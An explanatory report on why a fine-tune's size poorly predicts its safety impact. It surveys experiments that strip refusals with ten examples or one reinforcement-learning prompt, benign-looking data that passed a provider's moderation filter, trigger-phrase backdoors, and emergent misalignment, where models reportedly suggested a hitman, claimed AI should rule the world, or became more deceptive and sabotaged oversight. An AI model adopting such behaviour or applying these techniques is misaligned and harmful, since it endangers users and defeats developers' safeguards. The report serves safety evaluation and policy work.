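# Why the compute or data size of a fine-tune poorly predicts its safety impact

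## What a fine-tune is, and how its size and its effect on safety are measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a comparatively small dataset. The noun "fine-tune" can mean either this training or the change it produces in the model. Developers fine-tune language models to teach them a specialty such as radiology, give them a house style, correct faults that users have reported, or update their knowledge without repeating all of their training. Companies that did not help build a model also fine-tune it, either on a downloaded copy or through an interface that the model's owner rents out.

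Any of these changes may alter the model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended, so someone has to decide whether the changed model needs a new safety review. Reviews take time and money, and updates are frequent. Reviewing only the large updates would reduce the work, but a good deal of evidence suggests that size, measured in computation or training examples, is a poor guide to how a fine-tune affects safety. Stating this claim precisely requires some knowledge of how developers make a model and what they count.

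### How developers make and change a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that set the strength of the connections between its internal units. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

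The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then refines for use. After release, developers continue to adjust the model, often by further fine-tuning.

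The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives figures for the first two stages. The Qwen team pretrained its models on 18 trillion tokens, then trained them on two passes through a set of over a million examples of good answers. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed, the second of which rewarded harmlessness among other qualities. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, happens in this late part of the process, which can be small. Even if each of a million examples had filled the team's whole 32,768-token window, two passes would have come to about 66 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the pretraining text. A model thus learns to refuse through the same kind of training as the later fine-tunes that may disturb its refusals.

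Three fine-tuning methods recur in the evidence. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with desired answers, which makes the model more likely to give those answers. It works the same way as pretraining, but on chosen material.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers rather than copying supplied ones, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, for example, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

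LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small added set. Suppose one layer of a model holds its weights in a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers in that layer, or 0.8 percent of the 16.8 million in W.

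### Counting the size of a fine-tune

Developers and regulators count size in four ways:

- examples, the number of prompt-and-answer pairs or other items in the dataset;
- tokens, the amount of text that passes through the model during training, so that an example counts five times if the model sees it in five passes (or "epochs");
- steps, the number of times the algorithm updates the weights, each time after a batch of examples;
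- FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the training takes.

Tokens are the product of steps and tokens per step. A standard approximation leads from there to compute:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) credits this formula to work by Kaplan and colleagues from 2020. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models improve with scale, derives the 6 by adding the operations in two passes. The forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to 6. The formula is approximate because a fuller version has a further term that grows with the length of the text.

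Compute estimates need adjusting for LoRA because frozen weights take fewer operations than trainable ones. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training published models, applies a separate factor to frozen weights. The saving in compute is smaller than the 0.8 percent above might suggest. Frozen weights are still used in the forward pass, and the backward pass must still run through them to reach the added weights. LoRA skips only the calculation of the frozen weights' own gradients, which is about 2 of the 6 operations. A LoRA fine-tune therefore takes roughly two thirds of the compute of a full one on the same text, even when it trains a tiny fraction of the weights.

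Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the answers it scores, and this can take a lot of compute. With a 20-million-parameter chess model, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took between 5 and 32 percent of all compute in the runs that gave the best results for their budget.

Most of the fine-tunes at issue here are far smaller than that. Six thousand examples is the size of the dataset of insecure code with which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, made a model misbehave well outside programming. Assume 300 tokens per example and a single pass, which gives 1.8 million tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of pretraining, the formula gives:

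fine-tune: 6 × 32 billion × 1.8 million ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

pretraining: 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The number of parameters cancels out of the ratio, and the fine-tune's compute is one ten-millionth of the pretraining compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold of one third of the original training compute. That is about 3.3 million times what this fine-tune uses, and the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. To reach the threshold, a developer would need 6 trillion tokens, or 20 billion examples of this length. Even with 3,000 tokens per example and five passes, the fine-tune would fall short by a factor of about 67,000.

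This ratio depends on how much data the base model was pretrained on, as well as on the fine-tune. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on a large multilingual dataset, lists open models pretrained on between 1 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. Relative to pretraining, the same 1.8 million tokens would be 36 times larger for the model with the least pretraining data than for the model with the most.

The four counts can also rank two fine-tunes differently by size. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used the same number of examples, 14,624, from each of two public sets of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cost them $37.95 with Dolly and $17.42 with Alpaca, because Dolly contains more tokens. They also fine-tuned open models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on both sets, and by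 the formula the larger model needs about seven times the compute for the same text. A rule based on size therefore has to specify which count it uses, because that choice can change which updates a reviewer sees.

Two fine-tunes with the same number of examples, tokens, steps and FLOP can shift a model's weights by quite different distances, because none of these counts includes the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. The learning rate can also change within a single fine-tune, as when the Qwen team lowered it tenfold during supervised fine-tuning.

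### Measuring the effect on safety

The safety impact of a fine-tune is the change in a model's harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. To measure it, testers have to ask the model the same questions before and after the fine-tune. Researchers use several measures of harmful behaviour.

The most common safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. Fraser and colleagues measured it with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests spread evenly over 44 categories such as fraud, threats and unqualified medical advice. A second language model, trained for the benchmark on 2,640 labelled examples, judged whether each answer gave substantial help. Its agreement with human raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

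The misalignment rate is the share of answers to harmless or open questions that a judge scores as harmful or ill-intentioned. Betley and colleagues asked their models eight such questions, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out answers that made no sense. The rate was 0 percent for the original GPT-4o and 20 percent for the version fine-tuned on insecure code. Betley and colleagues call this result emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow flawed task.

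A third measure is how often a backdoor activates. A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Testers compare how often the behaviour appears with and without the trigger, so they need to know what the trigger is. Betley and colleagues produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, and a reviewer using an ordinary list of questions could miss the change.

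These measures can move independently, so a review that uses only one can miss a problem that the other would detect. An attack success rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, while a misalignment rate measures how often it produces harmful output that the user never asked for. In the comparison by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not show the same broad misalignment.

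Even within a single category of request, a model can comply more often without its answers becoming correspondingly more harmful. Fraser and colleagues used a tool to estimate how toxic a reader would find answers to hate-speech prompts. As they continued to fine-tune a small Llama model on Dolly, it complied with more of the benchmark's unsafe requests, but the average toxicity of its hate-speech answers changed much less. Some answers counted as compliance even though they were close to harmless.

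Safety scores also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tune of the open models five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance events such as the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, the share of unsafe requests that the Llama model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, although the data, the model and every measure of size were the same. Some of that spread comes from randomness in how the model generates its answers, but both kinds of randomness affect the score a reviewer gets from testing one model once.

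### What "poorly predicts" means

The claim that size poorly predicts safety impact applies to comparisons between fine-tunes that differ in their data, starting models and training settings. A reviewer who knew only the sizes of two such fine-tunes would do little better than chance at guessing which did more damage. Anyone who applies a size threshold, a rule that requires review only when a change exceeds a set amount of compute or data, faces the same problem, because the rule covers updates that have little in common beyond having a measurable size.

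A small fine-tune may greatly reduce a model's safety, while a large one may do no harm or may make the model safer. This does not mean that most small fine-tunes are dangerous.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets as the open models, with the same five passes. After fine-tuning, the open models complied with more unsafe requests than before, while GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer. The researchers think this is probably because OpenAI has built safeguards into its fine-tuning service, so the comparison doesn't isolate differences between the models. It is still a realistic comparison for a reviewer, who could not have predicted the difference from the number of examples or passes.

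The amount of training can still matter. A fine-tune of no steps changes nothing, and more training can add to the effect if the data, model and settings stay fixed. In all four pairings of open model and dataset that Fraser and colleagues tried, harmfulness either rose with further passes over the data or stayed at its already raised level. By their account, Qi and colleagues had earlier seen a small decrease in harmfulness between one pass and five, while Lyu and colleagues had seen a general rise.

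The size of a fine-tune is like the weight of a pill. Weight is almost useless for predicting the effects of pills that contain different drugs, though for any one drug the dose matters a great deal.

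## Experiments that remove refusals with very little training

Since 2023, several research groups have looked for the smallest fine-tune that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. They choose training data as an attacker would, to do as much damage as possible. Their results therefore show how much harm a fine-tune of a given size can do, which matters when setting a size threshold.

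### Ten examples in 2023

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) studied two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model whose weights OpenAI keeps private, though customers could pay to fine-tune it through an interface. Llama-2-7b-Chat is an open-weight model from Meta that anyone can download. The researchers assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

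They first fine-tuned both models on harmful instructions paired with answers that followed them. Five passes over ten such pairs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent, for less than $0.20. The same ten pairs raised Llama's rate from 0.3 to 50 percent in five training steps. None of the training pairs appeared in the test, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general. OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not block the fine-tuning job.

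A stricter check might have caught those pairs, so Qi and colleagues also wrote ten conversations that contained nothing toxic but trained the model to identify as an assistant that always obeys. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0 to 7.3 percent after three passes through the data, 49.1 percent after five and 87.3 percent after ten. Llama's rate was already 54.2 percent after three passes, peaked at 72.1 percent after five and was 68.2 percent after ten. The amount of training therefore made a large difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo and a modest one to Llama. The testers invoked the new identity in every test question, so these rates apply to users who deliberately trigger it. The original models almost always refused when given the same wording.

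Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on benign data, in a single pass. Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent. Llama's rate rose from below 1 percent to 16.1 percent with Alpaca, 12.1 percent with Dolly and 18.8 percent with LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. Alpaca and Dolly each contain more than 14,000 examples, over a thousand times as many as the set of ten harmful pairs. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they raised the harmfulness rate less than a third as much as those ten pairs did, so a reviewer who checked only the larger jobs would have missed the most harmful one.

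Adding data could even reduce the harm. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful pairs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 91.8 percent, but mixing in 100 examples of refusals, which doubled the dataset, brought the rate down to 23.0 percent. Another set of 200 examples, half of them refusals and half harmful pairs containing a trigger phrase, produced a backdoor. The harmfulness rate was then 4.2 percent on the ordinary test and 63.3 percent when the trigger was present.

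Two other groups published similar results within weeks. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 100 examples, using no more than an hour on one GPU. The models answered between 0 and 25.5 percent of forbidden questions before fine-tuning and at least 98 percent afterward. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used 340 examples (87,743 tokens) to raise GPT-4's compliance on 59 test requests from 6.8 to 94.9 percent. The estimated cost was under $245, including about $63 for training.

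Some groups varied the number of harmful examples and found that the smallest sets were enough to cause most of the damage. The table gives the percentage of test requests that produced a harmful answer. Yang and colleagues used a different test and scoring method, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model and study | No fine-tune | 10 examples | 50 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
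| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Qi and colleagues | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 | – | – |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, Yang and colleagues | 0.0 | – | 93.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Zhan and colleagues found that about 30 of their 340 examples were enough to bring GPT-4's compliance close to 100 percent, although more of the answers were only partly harmful than with the full set. For data of this kind, the number of examples matters up to a few dozen and hardly at all beyond that. A threshold of 1,000 examples would be far above that range.

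OpenAI added safeguards after hearing of these attacks. Zhan and colleagues found that the company had begun to filter some harmful prompts, though their own training examples still passed. A month later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reported that the filter on GPT-4 fine-tuning blocked the harmful datasets it tested. Benign datasets passed, and fine-tuning on them raised GPT-4's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. These datasets were also small, with 100 examples in one and 1,000 in another.

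### One prompt in 2026

In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the training data to a single prompt. They tested fifteen open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The prompt was a fairly mild request for misinformation, and the researchers supplied no answer for the model to copy.

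The method is group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to the same prompt and is trained towards those that a second model scores above the group's average. Developers commonly use it to make models more helpful or better behaved. The Microsoft team changed the scoring criteria so that full compliance scored higher than caution.

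After this training, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 93 percent of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 13 percent. Compliance was at least 60 percent in each of the 44 categories, though the training prompt belonged to only one of them. On AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, attack success rates across the fifteen models were 0 to 55 percent before fine-tuning and 78 to 97 percent after. The three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the highest starting rates, between 36 and 55 percent. Scores after fine-tuning were lower on StrongREJECT, a stricter test, ranging between 46 and 72 percent, so the choice of benchmark affects how complete the removal appears.

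Besides reducing refusals, fine-tuning changed how harmful at least one model judged requests to be. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after fine-tuning. Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and it rated 93 of the requests as less harmful.

Most of the models kept most of their ability. Llama-3.1-8B's AdvBench rate rose from 5 to 95 percent, while its score stayed at 68.3 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge and fell from 84.4 to 81.3 percent on grade-school mathematics. A developer who ran only these capability tests would have seen almost nothing wrong. But some models lost ability. Qwen3-14B fell from 92.1 to 70.6 percent in mathematics, and one of the DeepSeek models fell from 58.6 to 25.0 percent on a test of following instructions.

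The effect spread less to other categories of harm in an image generator. The team fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion on 200 prompts for sexual images, which raised the rate of harmful output in that category from 56 to nearly 90 percent. The rates for violent and disturbing images rose by smaller and less consistent amounts. Ten prompts had a broadly similar effect to 200.

### Why one prompt can still take a lot of computing

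A dataset of one prompt can involve more training than its size suggests, because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text. Russinovich and colleagues had each model write eight answers per prompt and typically made 1 to 10 passes over the data. They also copied the prompt across several processors working in parallel. Their description of the training doesn't include total steps, tokens or GPU hours, so readers have to estimate the compute.

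Assume eight copies of the prompt, ten passes, 500 tokens per answer and a model with 14 billion parameters. Each token takes about 2 operations per parameter to write and 6 to learn from. Another 2 go on running the original model for comparison, which keeps the new model from drifting too far. Leaving out the scoring model, this gives:

answers: 8 × 8 × 10 = 640

tokens: 640 × 500 = 320,000

compute: 10 × 14 billion × 320,000 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

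That is about a thousand times the compute of one supervised pass over a single example of the same length, but it is still very little compared with pretraining. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the fifteen models, was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 34 million times as much compute as the fine-tune. Even if the estimate for the fine-tune is a hundred times too low, it used less than 1/300,000 of the pretraining compute. Counting examples greatly understates how much training took place, but a compute threshold set at any sizeable fraction of pretraining would also miss this fine-tune.

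*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning with 64 harmful prompts on five open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and reached an average attack success rate of 96 percent. It also varied the number of answers generated per prompt while keeping the prompts the same. Going from 4 to 16 answers, which takes roughly four times the compute, raised the success rate from 84.0 to 94.1 percent on Qwen3-8B but only from 96.9 to 97.0 percent on Llama-3-8B, which was already less resistant at 4 answers.

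They also varied the number of prompts. Llama-3-8B reached 89.1 percent with only ten prompts and 98.2 percent with 314. The training method mattered about as much as this thirtyfold change in data. On the same 64 prompts, supervised fine-tuning with harmful answers supplied reached 84.3 percent, while reinforcement learning reached 96.9 percent.

### How often ordinary updates do harm

Given these experiments, a threshold that guaranteed every exempt update was harmless would have to be below ten examples for supervised fine-tuning and below one prompt for reinforcement learning, so it would exempt almost nothing. The experiments don't show how often ordinary small updates, such as correcting a model's date format, do harm, because the researchers deliberately searched for damaging data.

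Many small updates may be harmless. According to *Attack via Overfitting* (2025), fine-tuning on a few harmless questions and answers barely changes a well-aligned model's safety, because the answers resemble what the model would have written anyway. The paper describes an attack that uses ten harmless examples, but it works only after an earlier round of fine-tuning has put the model into an abnormal state. Larger benign sets can do more. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) describes a carefully chosen benign set that removes refusals, and this attack worked better when it trained all the weights than when it used LoRA. Reviewing earlier work, Fraser and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning often weakens a model's safeguards significantly.

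None of these studies drew its fine-tunes from the updates that developers make in practice. Researchers also have more reason to study and publish a failure than an uneventful update, so the frequency of failures in published experiments can't be taken as the rate in routine maintenance. To measure that rate, researchers would need to run the same safety tests before and after each update in a representative sample of real updates.

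The choice of models also limits the evidence. The 2025 and 2026 reinforcement-learning experiments used only open-weight language models with at most 20 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues say their findings still need checking on larger and closed models. The attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 date from 2023. A company that runs its own fine-tuning service can filter the data or add safety examples, but someone who downloads a model can skip both steps.

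Microsoft (2026) notes that current safety training meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments. It advises teams to run safety evaluations alongside the usual capability tests whenever they adapt a model, and it names no minimum fine-tune size below which teams could skip the safety evaluations.

### Small fine-tunes that add refusals

Very small datasets can also make a model refuse more. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten safety examples improved the safety of three reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) about as much as 1,000 did. However, on a test for excessive refusal, the models relied heavily on stock refusals memorised from the training data. Testing only for harmful compliance would have shown the improvement but not this side effect.

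*Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses a single refusal example, selected from 10,000 candidates, to repair models that had been fine-tuned on 100 to 1,000 harmful examples. The attack success rate after the repair varied by only one or two percentage points depending on which model had written the refusal example.

Liu and colleagues had less success repairing a model that they had attacked with reinforcement learning. They reused the same 64 prompts and reversed the reward so that refusals scored highest. On a DeepSeek model without dedicated safety training, this cut the attack success rate from 29 percent to 0.4 percent. On the attacked Llama-3-8B, the rate went only from 96.9 to 96.5 percent, while its general usefulness score fell from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10. With the same prompts and reward, the outcome depended on the state of the model before the fine-tune.

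## Experiments in which narrow training changes behaviour broadly

The fine-tunes described so far mostly weakened refusals, so models complied with harmful requests more often. Emergent misalignment, which researchers first reported in February 2025, does a different kind of damage because it affects users who have asked for nothing harmful.

### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues first produced the effect with the 6,000 examples of insecure code mentioned earlier. In each example, a user asks for help with an ordinary programming task and gets code with a security flaw. For instance, one user wants a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. The answers contain only code. The team searched the data for security-related words, checked variable names and removed all comments, so nothing in the text indicates that the code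 is unsafe.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new programming tasks, while the original model rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to the eight open questions 20 percent of the time. When a user was fed up with their husband, it suggested a hitman, and when asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should rule the world. The model's behaviour also worsened on two larger public benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, and Machiavelli, which tests whether it breaks ethical norms in social situations.

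To find the cause, the team repeated the fine-tune with two control datasets. One paired the same 6,000 requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Neither control produced similar misalignment.

All three datasets have the same number of examples, so they would fall on the same side of any threshold counted in examples. Counting tokens instead might even rank the teaching version highest, because its requests contain an extra explanation.

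The secure-code control shows that the content of the answers matters. The teaching control shows that content is not the only factor, because the same flawed code did harm in one dataset but not in the other. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent explains the difference. An assistant that gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user looks malicious, while one that supplies it on request looks helpful. Training may strengthen whichever character fits the examples, and later work on "persona features" inside models supports this idea to some extent.

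In the referee reports *Nature* published with *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one referee thought that talk of perceived intent treated the model too much like a person. The mention of teaching might instead act as a strong benign cue that stops the model from carrying what it learned into other conversations. Under either explanation, a reviewer would have to read the requests together with the answers to tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

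The same 6,000 examples had very different effects on different models. Betley and colleagues report a misalignment rate of about 50 percent for OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1, almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini and very little on GPT-3.5. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code causes this misalignment only in versions specialised for programming.

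Betley and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment. If that held generally, higher fine-tuning compute would suggest greater risk, because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship with model size across eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The study measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average change was 0.57 for a Ministral model with 14 billion parameters, 0.31 for a Llama model with 70 billion and 0.001 for a Qwen model with 27 billion. The Qwen result may be so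 low because LoRA reached only part of that model's unusual architecture.

Specialists do not seem to have foreseen this. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, Betley and colleagues found the effect by chance and surveyed AI safety researchers before publishing it. The team later wrote that the finding had surprised researchers and that, to its knowledge, nobody had predicted such behaviour. A reviewer who had read the whole dataset in 2024 would therefore have had little reason to test the model on unrelated topics such as marriage advice.

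### Other narrow datasets

Betley and colleagues also found the effect with a dataset that contained no code. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, which produced many numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting 14,927 sequences. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the test question followed the format of the training data, with a few numbers before it and a demand for a short list as the answer. Fine-tuning on sequences that GPT-4o had written without the instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, caused almost no misalignment.

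Other groups soon found the effect with ordinary prose, and Betley and colleagues summarise several of these studies. Turner and colleagues wrote three datasets of 6,000 examples each, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Fine-tuning on them produced misalignment rates of up to 40 percent, and more than 95 percent of the answers were coherent. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. The misalignment rates were 48, 40 and 51 percent respectively for GPT-4.1, and 18, 5 and 14 percent for the open model Qwen3-32B.

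Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, extended the list to career advice, car maintenance and other subjects. They found that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so a reviewer who skims a dataset for anything alarming could miss the more harmful examples. However, when the same group trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

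Domingues and colleagues used controls like the secure-code one for twelve of their thirteen datasets. Each control dataset paired the same requests with good answers, and they trained on it with the same settings and random seed. The control models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so neither training on medical or financial questions nor the amount of training in these fine-tunes is enough to cause the effect.

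The number of trained weights can also be tiny. Betley and colleagues report that the effect persists with a single LoRA adapter of rank one, the smallest rank possible. In the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, such an adapter trains 8,192 numbers, equal to about 0.05 percent of the number of weights in the layer. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage*, using the 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used a large scaling factor, which multiplies the adapter's influence on the model's output, so training few weights could still change the model's computation substantially.

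In all these datasets, the answers are flawed or come from a model told to be evil. In December 2025, some of the same researchers reported that innocuous data can also change a model broadly. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the innocuous datasets. Each example asks for the name of a bird, and the answer is one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 adopted a general 19th-century persona, while open models showed a much weaker effect. Other datasets in this line of work consist of harmless facts that together point to a particular person.

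A 19th-century persona is a broad change that no single example would lead a reviewer to expect, though it is not misalignment and a developer might find it merely odd. The dataset that produced it was about one thirtieth the size of the insecure-code set. The table lists the datasets discussed here whose number of examples is known.

| Training data | Examples | Model | Effect on unrelated questions |
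|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 6,000 | GPT-4o | 20 percent misaligned |
| Insecure code | 6,000 | GPT-4.1 | About 50 percent misaligned |
| Insecure code | 6,000 | GPT-4o-mini | Almost none |
| Secure code | 6,000 | GPT-4o | No similar misalignment |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | 6,000 | GPT-4o | No similar misalignment |
| "Evil" number sequences | 14,927 | GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, mostly in the format of the training data |
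| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 6,000 each | Open models | Up to 40 percent misaligned |
| Archaic bird names | 208 | GPT-4.1 | 19th-century persona |

### The dispute over how broad the effect is

Few critics deny that the effect exists. They question how far it reaches and how well the usual tests measure it.

The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. The misalignment rate was much lower on 48 pre-registered questions, and the referee pointed out that it was around 3 percent or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues replied that they had meant to show that the effect exists rather than to measure it exactly, and that the rate depends on the model and the questions. They added results for GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to the pre-registered questions much more often than GPT-4o did. They also argued that a model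 that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time.

That argument is fair for a single dangerous model, but comparing the rates of two fine-tunes is harder because the scores also depend on the judge. In *Position*, a critique of methods in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of answers several times, changing the version of the judge model, how its scores were combined, and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also note that many studies use a judge prompt that expresses worry that the model may be harmful, which could bias the scores.

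These problems affect comparisons between studies more than comparisons within one. Betley and colleagues asked the insecure-code model and its controls the same questions and used the same judge, so a lenient or strict judge cannot explain why only the insecure-code model became misaligned. But if one paper reports a rate of 20 percent and another reports 10 percent, the difference may come only from their questions or scoring rules.

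Some answers counted as broad misalignment may only reflect the subject of the training data. One of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice will give the same kind of advice in reply. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* therefore uses a second judgement to exclude answers on the training subject. Domingues and colleagues removed test items on the training subject and still found substantial changes in most of their models.

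Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect spreads beyond the training data but weakens as prompts become less similar to it. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. After fine-tuning, they had a judge score the answers for harm. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with a human annotator's, with a correlation of about 0.6.

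The team then changed the format of the training data but kept the content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as small programs, so that the same false statement about blood donation appeared in the output of a function instead of in a conversation. They also turned insecure code into advice about programming. The conversational versions caused more misalignment, and the code versions reduced the rate by 52.5 percent on average. The likely reason is that the test questions are conversational too. Betley and colleagues had seen the same relationship when they changed the format of the test instead. Their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in Python, and some models that had seemed unaffected began to give them.

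Format therefore affects both how far the effects of training spread and whether a test detects the spread. A reviewer who put only conversational questions to a model trained on code might underestimate the damage, and would not be able to tell this from the number of training examples.

Li and colleagues also dispute that the fine-tuned models acquired a general evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, harm did not consistently fall with distance from the training data. The average correlation between harm and distance was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. This weakens the view that fine-tuning made the models bad in every respect. The effect could still be broad in the everyday sense, because distance inside a model need not match a person's idea of which subjects are related, and a person would not consider marriage advice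 close to a function that copies files.

Other work confirms that the damage is uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmlessness scores can range from 73 to 99 out of 100 depending on the question. Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, averaged over their eight open models, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on their scale. Training on wrong answers to mathematics problems also produced a rate of 0.00 on the standard questions, while deception rose by 0.31.

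Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset that Domingues and colleagues tried, the rate on the standard questions correlated strongly with the average change in their eight behaviours, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical standard rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour, most often deception. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

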